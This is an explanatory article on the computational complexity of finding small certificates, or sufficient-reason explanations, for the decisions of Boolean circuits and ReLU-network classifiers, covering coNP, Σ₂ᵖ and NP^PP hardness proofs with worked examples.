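# The computational complexity of finding small explanations for classifier decisions

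## What counts as a small explanation, and how is the difficulty of finding one measured?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A bank may use one to accept or refuse loan applications, and a hospital may use one to mark scans as healthy or suspicious. One exact way to explain such a decision is to give a short list of the input's features that settle it, whatever the other features are. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires, calls such a list a certificate. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Certification with an NP oracle*, trace the search for small certificates to Leslie Valiant, who in 1984 needed them as one step in a method for learning logical formulas from examples. Researchers became interested in certificates as explanations of machine-learning models much later.

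A certificate is a set of an input's features that guarantees the classifier's decision, whatever the other features are. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a machine that rejects a paper submitted to a journal because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two features are a certificate if the machine would reject any paper that had them. Many popular explanation methods give no such guarantee, including those that score the importance of each pixel. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) objects that explanations without a guarantee can fit opposite decisions, as in one published example that was consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one. A certificate rules this out by definition, but providing the guarantee takes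 more computation.

### The classifier as a circuit

In most of this literature, a classifier is a Boolean function f that maps n features, each 0 or 1, to an output of 0 or 1. Barceló and colleagues adopt this restriction because it keeps the setting simple and still covers a fair number of practical cases.

How hard it is to find certificates depends on how the function is written down. A complete table of outputs has 2ⁿ rows, and given this table, every search discussed below would take time polynomial in the table's length. But for a hundred features the table would have about 10³⁰ rows, too many to write out. The function is instead given by a compact description. The standard one is a Boolean circuit, in which wires lead from the features through AND, OR and NOT gates to a single output. Finding certificates is difficult because the circuit is so much shorter than the table it represents.

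A small function from Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, will serve as the example throughout:

Φ = (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃

Its circuit has three gates. A neural network can do the same job. The usual building block of such a network, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result on if it is positive and 0 otherwise; in symbols, ϱ(z) = max(0, z). If a and b are bits, then ϱ(a + b − 1) equals a AND b, ϱ(1 − a) equals NOT a, and 1 − ϱ(1 − a − b) equals a OR b. Putting the pieces together turns Φ into

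1 − ϱ(1 − ϱ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ϱ(1 − x₃)).

At input (1,1,0), both inner units output 1, the outer unit receives −1 and outputs 0, and the expression gives 1. At (1,0,1), both inner units output 0, the outer unit outputs 1, and the expression gives 0. The expression agrees with the circuit on these two inputs and on the other six.

One can replace the gates of any circuit in this way. Wäldchen and colleagues note that weights and constants of −1, 0 and 1 suffice and that the resulting network has about the same width and depth as the circuit. A method that quickly found small certificates for every ReLU network would therefore also find them quickly for every circuit. So a proof that the problem is hard for circuits also proves that it is hard for ReLU networks as a class, but not that it is hard for any particular trained network.

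### Certificates, exact and approximate

Let x be an input whose classification by a classifier f needs explaining, and let S be a set of features. S is a certificate for f at x if f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S. The set of all n features is always a certificate, but a trivial one. Barceló and colleagues observe that a certificate gives more information about the decision when it fixes fewer features.

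The function Φ outputs 1 at x = (1,1,0). Three features give only eight candidate sets, few enough to check by hand.

| Features held at their values | Inputs that agree with x on them | Of these, inputs with output 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | not a certificate |
| {1} | 4 | 3 | not a certificate |
| {2} | 4 | 3 | not a certificate |
| {3} | 4 | 4 | minimum-size certificate |
| {1,2} | 2 | 2 | subset-minimal certificate, but not the smallest |
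| {1,3} | 2 | 2 | certificate with a superfluous feature |
| {2,3} | 2 | 2 | certificate with a superfluous feature |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 | certificate with superfluous features |

Holding x₃ at 0 makes NOT x₃ true, and the output is then 1 whatever x₁ and x₂ are. Holding x₁ and x₂ at 1 has the same effect through the other half of the formula. Neither {1} nor {2} is enough alone, so nothing can go from {1,2} without spoiling it. A certificate with this property, that none of its proper subsets is a certificate, is subset-minimal. A minimum-size certificate has the fewest features of all certificates for that input, and here only {3} qualifies. (It is subset-minimal too, as every minimum-size certificate must be.)

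The certificates in the three-feature example differ in size by only one feature, but the difference can be much larger. If we replace x₁ AND x₂ with a conjunction of a thousand features, and take the input where all thousand are 1 and the last feature is 0, then the last feature alone is a certificate. The other thousand together are also a certificate, and none of them can be dropped.

One input can have several minimum-size certificates. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when a string of eight bits contains three consecutive zeros. The string 01000010 has zeros in positions 3 to 6, so positions 3 to 5 form one certificate and positions 4 to 6 form another.

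Cert(f, x) is the size of the smallest certificate for f at x, and Cert(f) is the largest such size over all inputs. In the running example, Cert(Φ, (1,1,0)) = 1, but at (1,1,1) x₃ no longer helps and the smallest certificate is {1,2}. No input needs more than two features, so Cert(Φ) = 2.

Requiring that the output never change is too strict for some purposes. Wäldchen and colleagues point to images, where altering a small region is often enough to change a network's output, so a certificate has to cover large portions of the picture even if the object in it is small. They therefore allow the output to change occasionally. A set S is an ε-error certificate if, when the features in S keep their values and the others are random, the output stays the same with probability at least 1 − ε. Here, each random feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal chance; another distribution would give other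 probabilities. In the example, {1} keeps the output with probability 3/4, so it is a 1/4-error certificate. If an error of 3/8 is allowed, even the empty set qualifies, because Φ outputs 1 on five of its eight inputs. When a classifier gives nearly every input the same answer, that answer has tiny ε-error certificates that explain very little.

Terminology varies across research communities. Barceló and colleagues call a certificate a sufficient reason. Logicians call it an implicant, and a prime implicant if it is subset-minimal. Marques-Silva calls a subset-minimal certificate an abductive explanation, the answer to a "Why?" question. Wäldchen and colleagues use the term δ-relevant set, where δ = 1 − ε, for what is also called a δ-sufficient reason.

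Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, are a closely related kind of explanation. An anchor is a condition on the input under which the classifier keeps its output with probability at least δ, for inputs drawn at random from the neighbourhood of x rather than uniformly from the whole input space. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the anchor with the largest coverage, which is the fraction of random inputs that satisfy the condition. If the inputs are uniform, a condition that fixes k features has coverage 2⁻ᵏ, so maximizing coverage is equivalent to finding the smallest set of features.

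A contrastive explanation answers "Why not?" with the fewest changes to the input that flip the output. At (1,1,0), flipping the output takes two changes, setting x₃ to 1 and setting either x₁ or x₂ to 0.

### Checking, shortening and minimising

Checking whether a proposed set of features is a certificate means confirming that every input that agrees with x on the set gets the same decision as x. In the example, four inputs agree with x on {3}. For a set of 20 features out of 100, there are 2⁸⁰ such inputs, about 10²⁴, which is too many to check one at a time.

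Finding a subset-minimal certificate takes a series of such checks. The procedure starts with the whole input and goes through the features one at a time, dropping each one if the remaining features still form a certificate. The result depends on the order. At (1,1,0), trying the features in the order 1, 2, 3 leads to {3}, while trying feature 3 first leads to {1,2}, neither of which can then be dropped.

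Finding a minimum-size certificate requires knowing that no smaller set works, even one that shares no elements with the certificate found. There are 2ⁿ candidate sets, and each poses a separate checking problem.

Complexity theorists mostly work with yes-or-no questions, so they restate the task of finding a smallest certificate as one: given f, x and a number k, is there a certificate with at most k features? Barceló and colleagues explain why this restatement is harmless. If the yes-or-no question is hard, then finding a smallest certificate is also hard, because anyone who had found one could compare its size with k. Conversely, one can find the smallest size by asking the question for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer is yes.

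### The complexity classes

An algorithm is efficient in this theory if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, which here consists of the circuit and the features of x. This bound must hold for every circuit and every x. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such polynomial-time algorithms can answer. Whether a given set is a certificate for a decision tree is a question in P, because an algorithm can follow every branch that the fixed values permit and check whether they all end in the same output.

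NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. "Does S fail to be a certificate?" is in NP because a single counterexample proves a "yes" answer. For example, the input (1,0,1) shows that {1} is not a certificate at (1,1,0), since the two inputs agree on x₁ but Φ outputs 0 on (1,0,1). The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" answer has such a proof, so "Is S a certificate?" is in coNP.

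Theorists compare problems using reductions, which are polynomial-time translations of one problem into another that preserve the answers. For example, SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of 0s and 1s makes a given logical formula true. To solve it by checking certificates, we first evaluate the formula with every variable set to 0. If the formula is true there, the answer to SAT is yes. If it is false, we check whether the empty set is a certificate at that input. It is one exactly when the formula is false everywhere, which means the answer to SAT is no. A fast way to check certificates would therefore give a fast way to solve SAT.

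A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. SAT is complete for NP. Checking a certificate for a circuit is complete for coNP, an observation that Blanc and colleagues credit to Valiant.

An oracle is an imagined subroutine that answers any question in a given class in a single step, and A^B denotes the class A with an oracle for B. An NP oracle can check a certificate in one call by determining whether a counterexample exists. The closest practical equivalent is a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. SAT solvers have no good worst-case guarantee, but according to Marques-Silva, modern ones routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses. Marques-Silva therefore calls it a misconception that NP-hardness makes large problems unsolvable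 in practice.

The minimum-size question asks whether there is a set S of at most k features such that f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S. Questions of the form "there is a short object such that for all short objects a quickly checkable condition holds" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ. This class is also called NP^NP, because one can guess S and use an NP oracle to check it. (Here, "guess" means that the answer is yes if any guess would succeed.) The minimum-size question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, and Blanc and colleagues explain that a problem hard for this class stays intractable even if every call to a SAT solver takes one unit of time.

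More alternations of "there is" and "for all" give the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Deciding whether Cert(f) is at most k is one level up. It means deciding whether, for all x, there is a set S of at most k features such that all inputs y that agree with x on S have the same output as x.

Checking an ε-error certificate involves counting. #P is the class of problems of counting the objects that satisfy a quickly checkable condition, such as the inputs that agree with x on S and keep the output. For {1} at (1,1,0), there are three such inputs. PP is the corresponding class of yes-or-no problems, where the question is whether more than half of all assignments satisfy the condition. For {1} the answer is yes, because three out of four do. Theorists widely believe that exact counting is harder than anything in Σ₂ᵖ. Deciding whether a small ε-error certificate exists is in NP^PP,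 the class of problems that can be solved by guessing a solution, here a set, and checking it with an exact counting oracle.

An estimate is often good enough. BPP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time algorithm with random coin flips answers correctly with high probability, whatever the input. If a set of features is known to keep the output either at least 90% of the time or less than 80% of the time, trying random values for the other features quickly shows which. NP^BPP uses this kind of sampling instead of an exact count. By contrast, BPP^NP describes a fast randomized algorithm that may call an NP oracle, for instance to look for a certificate with a SAT solver.

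### What the hardness results assume

Checking a certificate is proven to be coNP-complete without any assumption. The further conclusion that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it depends on assuming P ≠ NP, which means that some questions have answers that are quick to verify but not quick to find. Most claims that a problem has no efficient algorithm are conditional in the same way. If P were equal to NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P, and even minimum-size certificates would be easy to find in theory. Nobody knows whether exact counting would become easy too. The claim that minimising stays hard even with a SAT solver needs the stronger assumption that the hierarchy does not collapse to a lower level. Ruling out efficient randomized algorithms as well requires assuming that NP is not contained in BPP.

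P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, although some related questions had been settled that autumn. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, on which theorists had based many finer lower bounds. It held that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a method that also counts the satisfying assignments. The running time is less than exponential but not polynomial, so results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected.

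OpenAI had announced its own refutation of ETH the day before. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider showed that the algorithm is no better than trying all assignments on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it makes no practical difference to anyone using a SAT solver on a real classifier.

In November both companies also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, had lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, and raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proof. In June the blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) predicted that P ≠ NP would not be proved within its writer's lifetime, because a proof must rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including those that do no searching. By late November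 Aaronson felt that a proof was "not far". Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, and that a proof of P = NP would not necessarily provide an algorithm fast enough to use.

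## How hard is it to find the smallest explanation that always holds?

Finding a minimum-size certificate requires choosing a set of features and checking that the set determines the classifier's output. Each task is hard by itself, and the combined problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ. Finding a certificate close to the smallest size is no easier.

### Checking a proposed set

The reduction from SAT in the previous section tests whether the empty set is a certificate, but checking larger sets is also coNP-complete. We can add any number of dummy features that the circuit ignores and put them all in the set. Checking that set still requires deciding whether a formula is constant.

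Barceló and colleagues prove the same for ReLU networks by turning a formula into an equivalent network in polynomial time. The construction mostly replaces gates with units, but each unit in a standard network receives signals only from the layer directly before it, so they insert units that pass a bit on unchanged wherever a wire of the circuit skips layers. They also note that their hardness results need only a small, fixed number of layers, so a network doesn't have to be very deep to be hard to explain.

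Blanc and colleagues use parities to show that finding small certificates is hard, assuming P ≠ NP. This doesn't follow immediately from the hardness of checking, because an algorithm might construct good certificates directly without being able to judge sets that someone else proposes. The parity of a block of bits is 1 if the block contains an odd number of 1s, so flipping any one bit changes it. Take a formula with r variables and replace each variable with the parity of its own block of r new bits, which gives a classifier with n = r² features. If the formula is constant, so is the classifier, and the empty set is a certificate for every input. If the formula is not constant, every certificate must fix the value of at least one old variable, which requires a whole block of r = √n features. If an efficient algorithm always returned certificates whose size stayed within some fixed function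 of Cert(f), we could tell from the size of its answer whether the formula is constant, and that would solve SAT.

Choosing the set is also hard, even when checking a given set is easy. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) consider a much weaker requirement, under which the output only has to stay the same when the features outside the set take one fixed list of default values, such as the placeholder that language models use for a masked word. A single run of the network can check whether a given set meets this requirement, but deciding whether some set of at most k features meets it is NP-complete.

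### Adding the choice of set

Verifying a certificate is coNP-complete, so a certificate with at most k features is not a short proof in the sense of NP. Deciding whether one exists is in Σ₂ᵖ, because an algorithm can guess the set of features and check it with an NP oracle, but this does not show that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The problem has the same "there exists, for all" form when the permitted size is a power of Cert(f), the certificate size needed for the worst-case input, and Blanc and colleagues found a randomized algorithm for that version that needs only an NP oracle.

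The hardness proof for the smallest certificate at a given input builds on work on simplifying logical formulas. A literal is a variable or its negation, a term is an AND of literals, and a formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, is an OR of terms. The running example Φ = (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃ is a DNF with two terms. According to *The complexity of formula minimization*, problems of finding the smallest equivalent circuit or formula inspired Meyer and Stockmeyer to define the polynomial hierarchy in the early 1970s. Completeness proofs came decades later. Umans (2001), in *The Minimum Equivalent DNF Problem and Shortest Implicants*, proved that minimising a DNF is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a result that dates from 1998. Ten years after that result, *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008) proved completeness for formulas with more layers of gates.

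Umans also studied a problem much closer to finding small certificates. Logicians call a certificate an implicant, which here means a set of literals that makes the formula true. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) defines the problem, Shortest Implicant Core, as taking a DNF and one of its implicants, called the core, and finding the shortest implicant that uses only literals from the core. Umans showed that this is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and Barceló and colleagues reduce it to the certificate problem for networks. The reduction is difficult because a certificate may use any feature of the input, not only those in the core.

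The running example shows what goes wrong if we convert Φ directly into a network. Let the core consist of x₁ and x₂, and let k = 1. Neither literal alone makes Φ true, so the answer to the core question is no. But the network has a certificate of size 1 at (1,1,0), an input that satisfies the core. That certificate is {3}, and feature 3 lies outside the core.

Barceló and colleagues make the outside features too expensive to use. They take k + 1 copies of the formula, let all copies share the core variables, give each copy its own version of every other variable, and join the copies with AND. For k = 1, the example becomes

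((x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃) AND ((x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₄).

At (1,1,0,0), holding x₃ at 0 secures only the first half. A certificate now needs both x₃ and x₄, or else both x₁ and x₂, so the answer for k = 1 is no, as it should be. In general, a set of at most k features cannot touch the private variables of all k + 1 copies. In a copy that it misses, only core variables can be keeping the formula true, so the core part of the set is already an implicant of the original formula. (The example printed in the paper is faulty, because its formula does have an implicant of the size that the text rules out. The proof does not depend on it.)

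This settles the case of 0/1 features. Bassan and colleagues extend the result to real-valued inputs, where the features outside the set may take any values within a given distance of x. Because one cannot guess a real number bit by bit, they look for a counterexample by guessing which ReLU units are active. For each pattern of active units, the network is a linear function, so linear programming can decide whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. The problem therefore stays in Σ₂ᵖ, and it is again complete for that class.

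Much simpler networks may be just as hard to explain. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study additive networks, which add up the outputs of several components and classify by whether the total is at least 0. If each component reads a single feature, the smallest certificate is comparatively easy to find. They state that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard once components may read some constant number of features. Their printed proof has a gap, because it starts from formulas in which no term has more than a constant number of literals and one term contains every variable. Such a formula has only a constant number of variables, so a brute-force search can solve it quickly.

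The theorem is still true, and three features per component are enough. A direct proof starts from a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem: given a list of clauses, each an OR of at most three literals over variables u and v, is there a choice of u for which no v satisfies all the clauses? Each variable uᵢ becomes two features, aᵢ and bᵢ, both 1 in the input to be explained. In the clauses, "bᵢ = 0" replaces uᵢ and "aᵢ = 0" replaces NOT uᵢ. The score is the number of violated clauses, minus ½, minus a large penalty for every pair in which aᵢ and bᵢ are both 0. An extra clause, u₀ OR NOT u₀, makes the score positive on the input to be explained. Let k be the number of pairs.

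A certificate must contain a feature from every pair, since otherwise both features in some pair could become 0 and the penalty would flip the output. That uses up all k features, so the certificate amounts to a choice of u that leaves v free. It is valid exactly when no v satisfies every clause. The certificate corresponds to "there is" in the original problem, and the free features to "for all".

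### Settling for a certificate that is not the smallest

An explanation does not have to be the very shortest to be useful, so one might hope for an algorithm that comes reasonably close. Blanc and colleagues show that this is just as hard. For every constant α > 0, it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to tell apart two cases:

- some certificate for f at x has at most k features;
- every certificate for f at x has more than k·n^(1−α) features.

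With 10,000 features and α = 1/4, the factor n^(1−α) is 1,000, the difference between an explanation of five features and one of more than 5,000. The whole input is always a certificate, so an algorithm that returns all n features is off by at most a factor of n, unless the empty set is also a certificate. The theorem means that no efficient algorithm can guarantee much better than that, even with a SAT solver. The theorem also applies to ReLU networks on 0/1 inputs, because circuits can be converted into such networks with the same features.

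The proof starts from Monotone Minimum Weight Word. This problem concerns a circuit C(u, v) that reads two strings of r bits each. C accepts u if C(u, v) = 1 for every v. The accepted strings form a nonempty monotone set, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 in an accepted string always gives another accepted string. The question is whether C accepts a string with at most k ones. Umans showed in 1999 that the smallest number of ones is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate within a factor of r^(1/5−α), and in 2001 Ta-Shma, Umans and Zuckerman raised the factor to r^(1−α).

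A natural first attempt is to use C itself as the classifier, with 2r features, and ask for a certificate at the all-ones input. This works in one direction. If C accepts a string with at most k ones, the positions of those ones are a certificate. Any input that agrees with them has at least those ones in its first half, so by monotonicity C accepts that half, and the output is 1 for every v.

The other direction fails. If every accepted string has many ones, a certificate made up only of u-features must be large, because its positions mark the ones of an accepted string. But a certificate can also use v-features. Consider C(u, v) = (u₁ AND u₂) OR v₁, which is the running example with its third feature reversed. The only accepted string is 11, which has two ones, but holding v₁ at 1 is enough to determine the output. If the conjunction had a thousand variables, the accepted string would need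 a thousand ones, while the certificate would still need only one feature. Barceló and colleagues had the same problem with features outside the core.

Blanc and colleagues respond by increasing the number of features needed to fix each bit of v. They compute v from a longer string z of m bits, so that the classifier becomes f(u, z) = C(u, D(z)), with n = r + m features. The simplest D again uses parities, with each bit of v being the parity of its own block of ℓ bits of z. As long as one bit of a block is free, the corresponding bit of v can take either value. Set ℓ = k·r^(1−α) + 1 (rounded up if necessary), and suppose that every string C accepts has more than k·r^(1−α) ones. A certificate that contains a whole block is then larger than k·r^(1−α). A certificate that contains no whole block leaves every v possible, so its u-features must be a certificate by themselves, which requires more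 than k·r^(1−α) of them.

This construction can increase the number of features n to about r², because it has r blocks and each may need almost r bits. A factor of r^(1−α) is then only about n^(1/2−α/2), which is close to √n rather than n. Using many copies of each outside variable, as Barceló and colleagues do, would run into the same limit. For real-valued inputs, Bassan and colleagues prove Σ₂ᵖ-hardness for factors up to n^(1/2−α) by a reduction from Shortest Implicant Core.

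Parities are wasteful because each block protects only one bit of v, whereas a bit-fixing disperser protects all of them together. Such a disperser is a function from m bits to r bits that still takes all 2^r possible values after a large number of its input bits are fixed, whichever bits they are and whatever their values. In 2012, Gabizon and Shaltiel described an efficient way to construct such functions. With m = 3r, fixing any 2r − (log 3r)^c bits of z, for some constant c, does not exclude any v.

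For large r, that number exceeds r, while k·r^(1−α) is at most r because a string of r bits has at most r ones. Restricting v at all therefore takes more features than the bound allows, as with parities, but the classifier now has only 4r features. Since r^(1−α) is within a constant factor of n^(1−α), a slightly larger α compensates for the difference.

It was not obvious that the factor could be raised from √n to nearly n, because for a related problem the hardness factor cannot go much beyond a square root unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Dick and Umans study how to delete terms from a DNF without changing its function, keeping as few literals as possible. For a DNF of length L that depends on all its variables, they prove that approximation within L^(1/2−α) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and they give a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle that achieves a factor of order √L. If the formula has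 at least √L variables, the algorithm returns it unchanged, because any equivalent formula must mention them all. Otherwise it greedily selects terms that cover many new satisfying assignments per literal.

### How many calls to a SAT solver?

A SAT solver can check a certificate in one call, but no algorithm that runs in polynomial time, not counting the solver's own work, can find minimum-size certificates for all circuits unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Such an algorithm could make only polynomially many calls, on formulas of polynomial length. If it existed, every problem in Σ₂ᵖ would have an algorithm of this kind, which would collapse the hierarchy. The hierarchy would also collapse if the algorithm flipped coins or returned certificates up to n^(1−α) times larger than the smallest.

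Some papers claim more than Σ₂ᵖ-hardness implies. Refaeli and colleagues, for example, write that in the worst case the task requires exponentially many verification queries, which are calls to a program that checks one property of a network. Assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, Σ₂ᵖ-hardness rules out a polynomial number of calls. It does not rule out a number such as n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

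An unconditional proof that the search needs many solver calls, or even one, would be a major breakthrough because it would also prove P ≠ NP. If P = NP, the search needs no solver. *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* makes a similar point about finding the smallest circuit equivalent to a given one. Ruling out even an algorithm that treats the given circuit as a black box and submits all its NP questions at once would prove P ≠ NP.

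Counting solver calls is also misleading unless one limits the length of each call. A set of features is a certificate for x exactly when it contains, for every input y with a different output, at least one feature on which x and y differ. For Φ at (1,1,0), the inputs with output 0 are (0,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1). They differ from (1,1,0) on {1,2,3}, {1,3} and {2,3}, and the smallest set that shares a feature with each of these is {3}. One could write out this condition for any classifier and ask a solver, in a single call, for a set of at most k features that satisfies it, but the formula may need close to 2ⁿ clauses.

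A certificate remains valid when features are added, so when k is small, one can test every set of exactly k features with one short call for each. For 100 features, this takes at most 161,700 calls if k = 3, but about 1.7 × 10¹³ if k = 10. For any fixed k, the number of calls grows no faster than nᵏ, which is polynomial in the number of features n. The problem's hardness therefore comes from cases where k grows with n.

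## Why does allowing a small error bring in counting?

Wäldchen and colleagues allow a small error because they expect an exact certificate for an image to cover most of the image. They infer this from adversarial patches, which are small regions that an attacker pastes into a picture to change a network's answer. They did not measure the certificates of any trained network.

An artificial classifier shows how extreme the effect can be. Suppose it reads 1,000 bits and outputs the first one, except that it outputs 0 whenever a 20-bit hash of the input (a scrambled summary that behaves like a random number) is all zeros. The exception affects about one input in a million, so at an ordinary input x with x₁ = 1, fixing only the first feature keeps the output with probability 0.999999. But if a set leaves 30 features free, about a billion inputs agree with x on the fixed features, and roughly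 a thousand of them are exceptions. A certificate has to exclude every exception, so it must fix more than 970 of the 1,000 features.

Practical methods already tolerate error. Anchors and several other methods draw random values for the features outside a set and estimate how often the output changes. Common tests for comparing explanations do the same. Bassan and colleagues found that the sets Anchors produces for image classifiers contained, on average, 9% of the pixels for handwritten digits and about 20% for two collections of photographs. For the digits, the prediction stayed the same in 91% of the test images when the other pixels took random values.

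How often the output changes depends on how one draws the other features. Wäldchen and colleagues draw them uniformly, and defend this with the example of a faulty boat detector that responds to water instead of boats. If the random completions come only from realistic pictures, in which boats float on water, then fixing the boat's pixels means the completions also contain water, and the boat looks like the reason for the decision. With uniform completions, the output stays the same only if the fixed pixels include the water. But, as Bassan and colleagues stress, mixing fixed pixels with random ones produces pictures unlike those in the training data, and the network's response to them may be misleading.

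### The problem and the theorem

Wäldchen and colleagues call their problem δ-Relevant-Input. Given a Boolean circuit f, an input x and a number k, it asks whether there is a set S of at most k features such that

P(f(y) = f(x) | y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

where y is uniformly random. Such a set is an ε-error certificate with ε = 1 − δ. For the running example Φ = (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃ at (1,1,0), with δ = 3/4 and k = 1, the answer is yes, and any of the three features will do.

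The threshold δ is part of the problem's definition, not its input, just as the 3 is part of the definition of 3-SAT. Each δ therefore gives a separate problem, and the theorem is that all those with δ strictly between 0 and 1 are NP^PP-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, proved this only for δ of at least 1/2. Smaller thresholds are of little use for explanation, because the output may then change more often than not, but including them shows that the hardness doesn't depend on a particular choice of δ.

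The theorem also applies to ReLU networks on 0/1 inputs, since these can imitate circuits. Bassan and colleagues state the same hardness for networks with continuous inputs. The proof of the original theorem starts from a problem in conjunctive normal form (CNF), meaning an AND of clauses, but the classifiers it constructs are general circuits. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) incorrectly describes the theorem as one about CNF classifiers.

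Checking even a single set is PP-hard, and PP problems are hard because the majority can be extremely narrow. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) points out that the probability in question may differ from 1/2 by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the size of the input.

### Why a counting oracle is enough

A nondeterministic algorithm can solve the problem by guessing a set S of at most k features and checking it with a PP oracle. The only obstacle is that the oracle compares probabilities with 1/2, while the problem requires a comparison with δ.

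Wäldchen and colleagues shift the threshold by adding random bits. Suppose that f(x) = 1 (otherwise, negate f) and that δ is greater than 1/2. Let P(f) be the probability that f outputs 1 when the features in S keep their values. They take a function Π of some new bits and query the oracle on f AND Π. Since the new bits are independent of the old ones, f AND Π is true with probability P(f) · P(Π). They choose Π so that this product exceeds 1/2 exactly when P(f) is at least δ.

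Take the set {1} in the running example, with δ = 3/4. Four inputs agree with (1,1,0) on this set, so P(f) is a multiple of 1/4, and the oracle must distinguish 3/4 from 2/4. Let Π be r₁ OR r₂, which is true with probability 3/4. If P(f) is 3/4, the product of the two probabilities is 9/16, which is more than half. If P(f) were 2/4, the product would be 3/8, which is less than half.

When S leaves more features free, the possible values of P(f) lie closer together, so P(Π) must be more exact. With 80 free features, the values are 2⁻⁸⁰ apart, and for δ = 3/4, P(Π) must be a tiny amount above 2/3. The construction approaches such a target by joining ANDs of fresh bits with OR. The bit r₁ alone is true with probability 1/2, and r₁ OR (r₂ AND r₃) with probability 5/8. Adding an AND of four more bits raises the probability to about 0.648. Each new term at least halves the remaining distance, so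 a number of bits proportional to n² is enough. (Comparing a random binary number with a fixed one needs only about n bits.) If δ is 1/2 or less, the construction raises the probability with OR instead of lowering it with AND.

This proves that the problem is in NP^PP. The proof that it is hard for the class is longer.

### The hardness proof

The proof starts from E-Maj-Sat, which Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk introduced in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998) and proved NP^PP-complete. Given a CNF formula whose variables are split into u₁ to uₘ and the rest, the problem asks whether some assignment to the u-variables makes the formula true for more than half of all assignments to the rest. This is SAT when every variable is a u-variable, and the PP-complete majority problem when none is.

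The running example can serve as an instance, since Φ is equivalent to the CNF formula (x₁ OR NOT x₃) AND (x₂ OR NOT x₃). Let x₁ be the only u-variable. The answer is yes, because setting x₁ to 1 makes Φ true for three of the four assignments to x₂ and x₃. If x₁ is 0, Φ is true for only two of the four, which is not a majority.

Finding an ε-error certificate differs from this problem in three ways. One only chooses which features keep their current values, rather than assigning values to them. One can choose any features, not just those in a designated group. The threshold is "at least δ" instead of "more than 1/2".

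To turn the choice of a value into the choice of a feature, Wäldchen and colleagues give each variable uᵢ a twin vᵢ. In the input x, every u is 0 and every v is 1. Holding uᵢ at its value stands for assigning 0, and holding vᵢ stands for assigning 1. The twin that remains random may disagree with the one that is held, so the construction adds a random bit t that neutralises all disagreements:

Φ′ = Φ(u, r) XOR (t AND "u and v differ somewhere"),

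where r stands for the remaining variables. If u and v differ, t flips the value of Φ half the time, and the output is a fair coin toss whatever Φ is. These cases contribute equally many 0s and 1s and cannot tip the majority. If u and v agree, t has no effect, and only Φ matters.

For the running example, with u in place of x₁, the possible choices give these probabilities:

| Features held | Meaning | Probability that Φ′ is 1 |
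|---|---|---|
| v | assign 1 to x₁ | 5/8 |
| u | assign 0 to x₁ | 1/2 |
| u and v | contradictory | 1/2 |
| neither | no assignment | 9/16 |

Holding v gives a majority and holding u does not, as in the original problem. Holding both twins is useless because 0 and 1 never agree, so the output is always equally likely to be 0 or 1. (The table also shows that adding a feature to an ε-error certificate can make it worse, which is impossible for exact certificates.) Holding neither gives a majority here, but one can always hold a single twin instead, because the probability for neither is the average of those for u alone and v alone. If that average is above 1/2, at least one of the two is as well. One can therefore assume that a successful set holds exactly one twin from each pair, and read off an assignment from it.

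So far, only the 2m twins can be held, but δ-Relevant-Input allows holding any features, up to k in total. The next construction sets k = 2m and gives each twin a partner, a new feature with the value 1. For each twin, it also joins to the formula, by AND, the clause "the twin has its original value, or its partner is 1". Holding either the twin or its partner makes the clause certain. Holding the partner leaves the twin random, so each clause uses up one of the 2m permitted features whether or not the twin is held.

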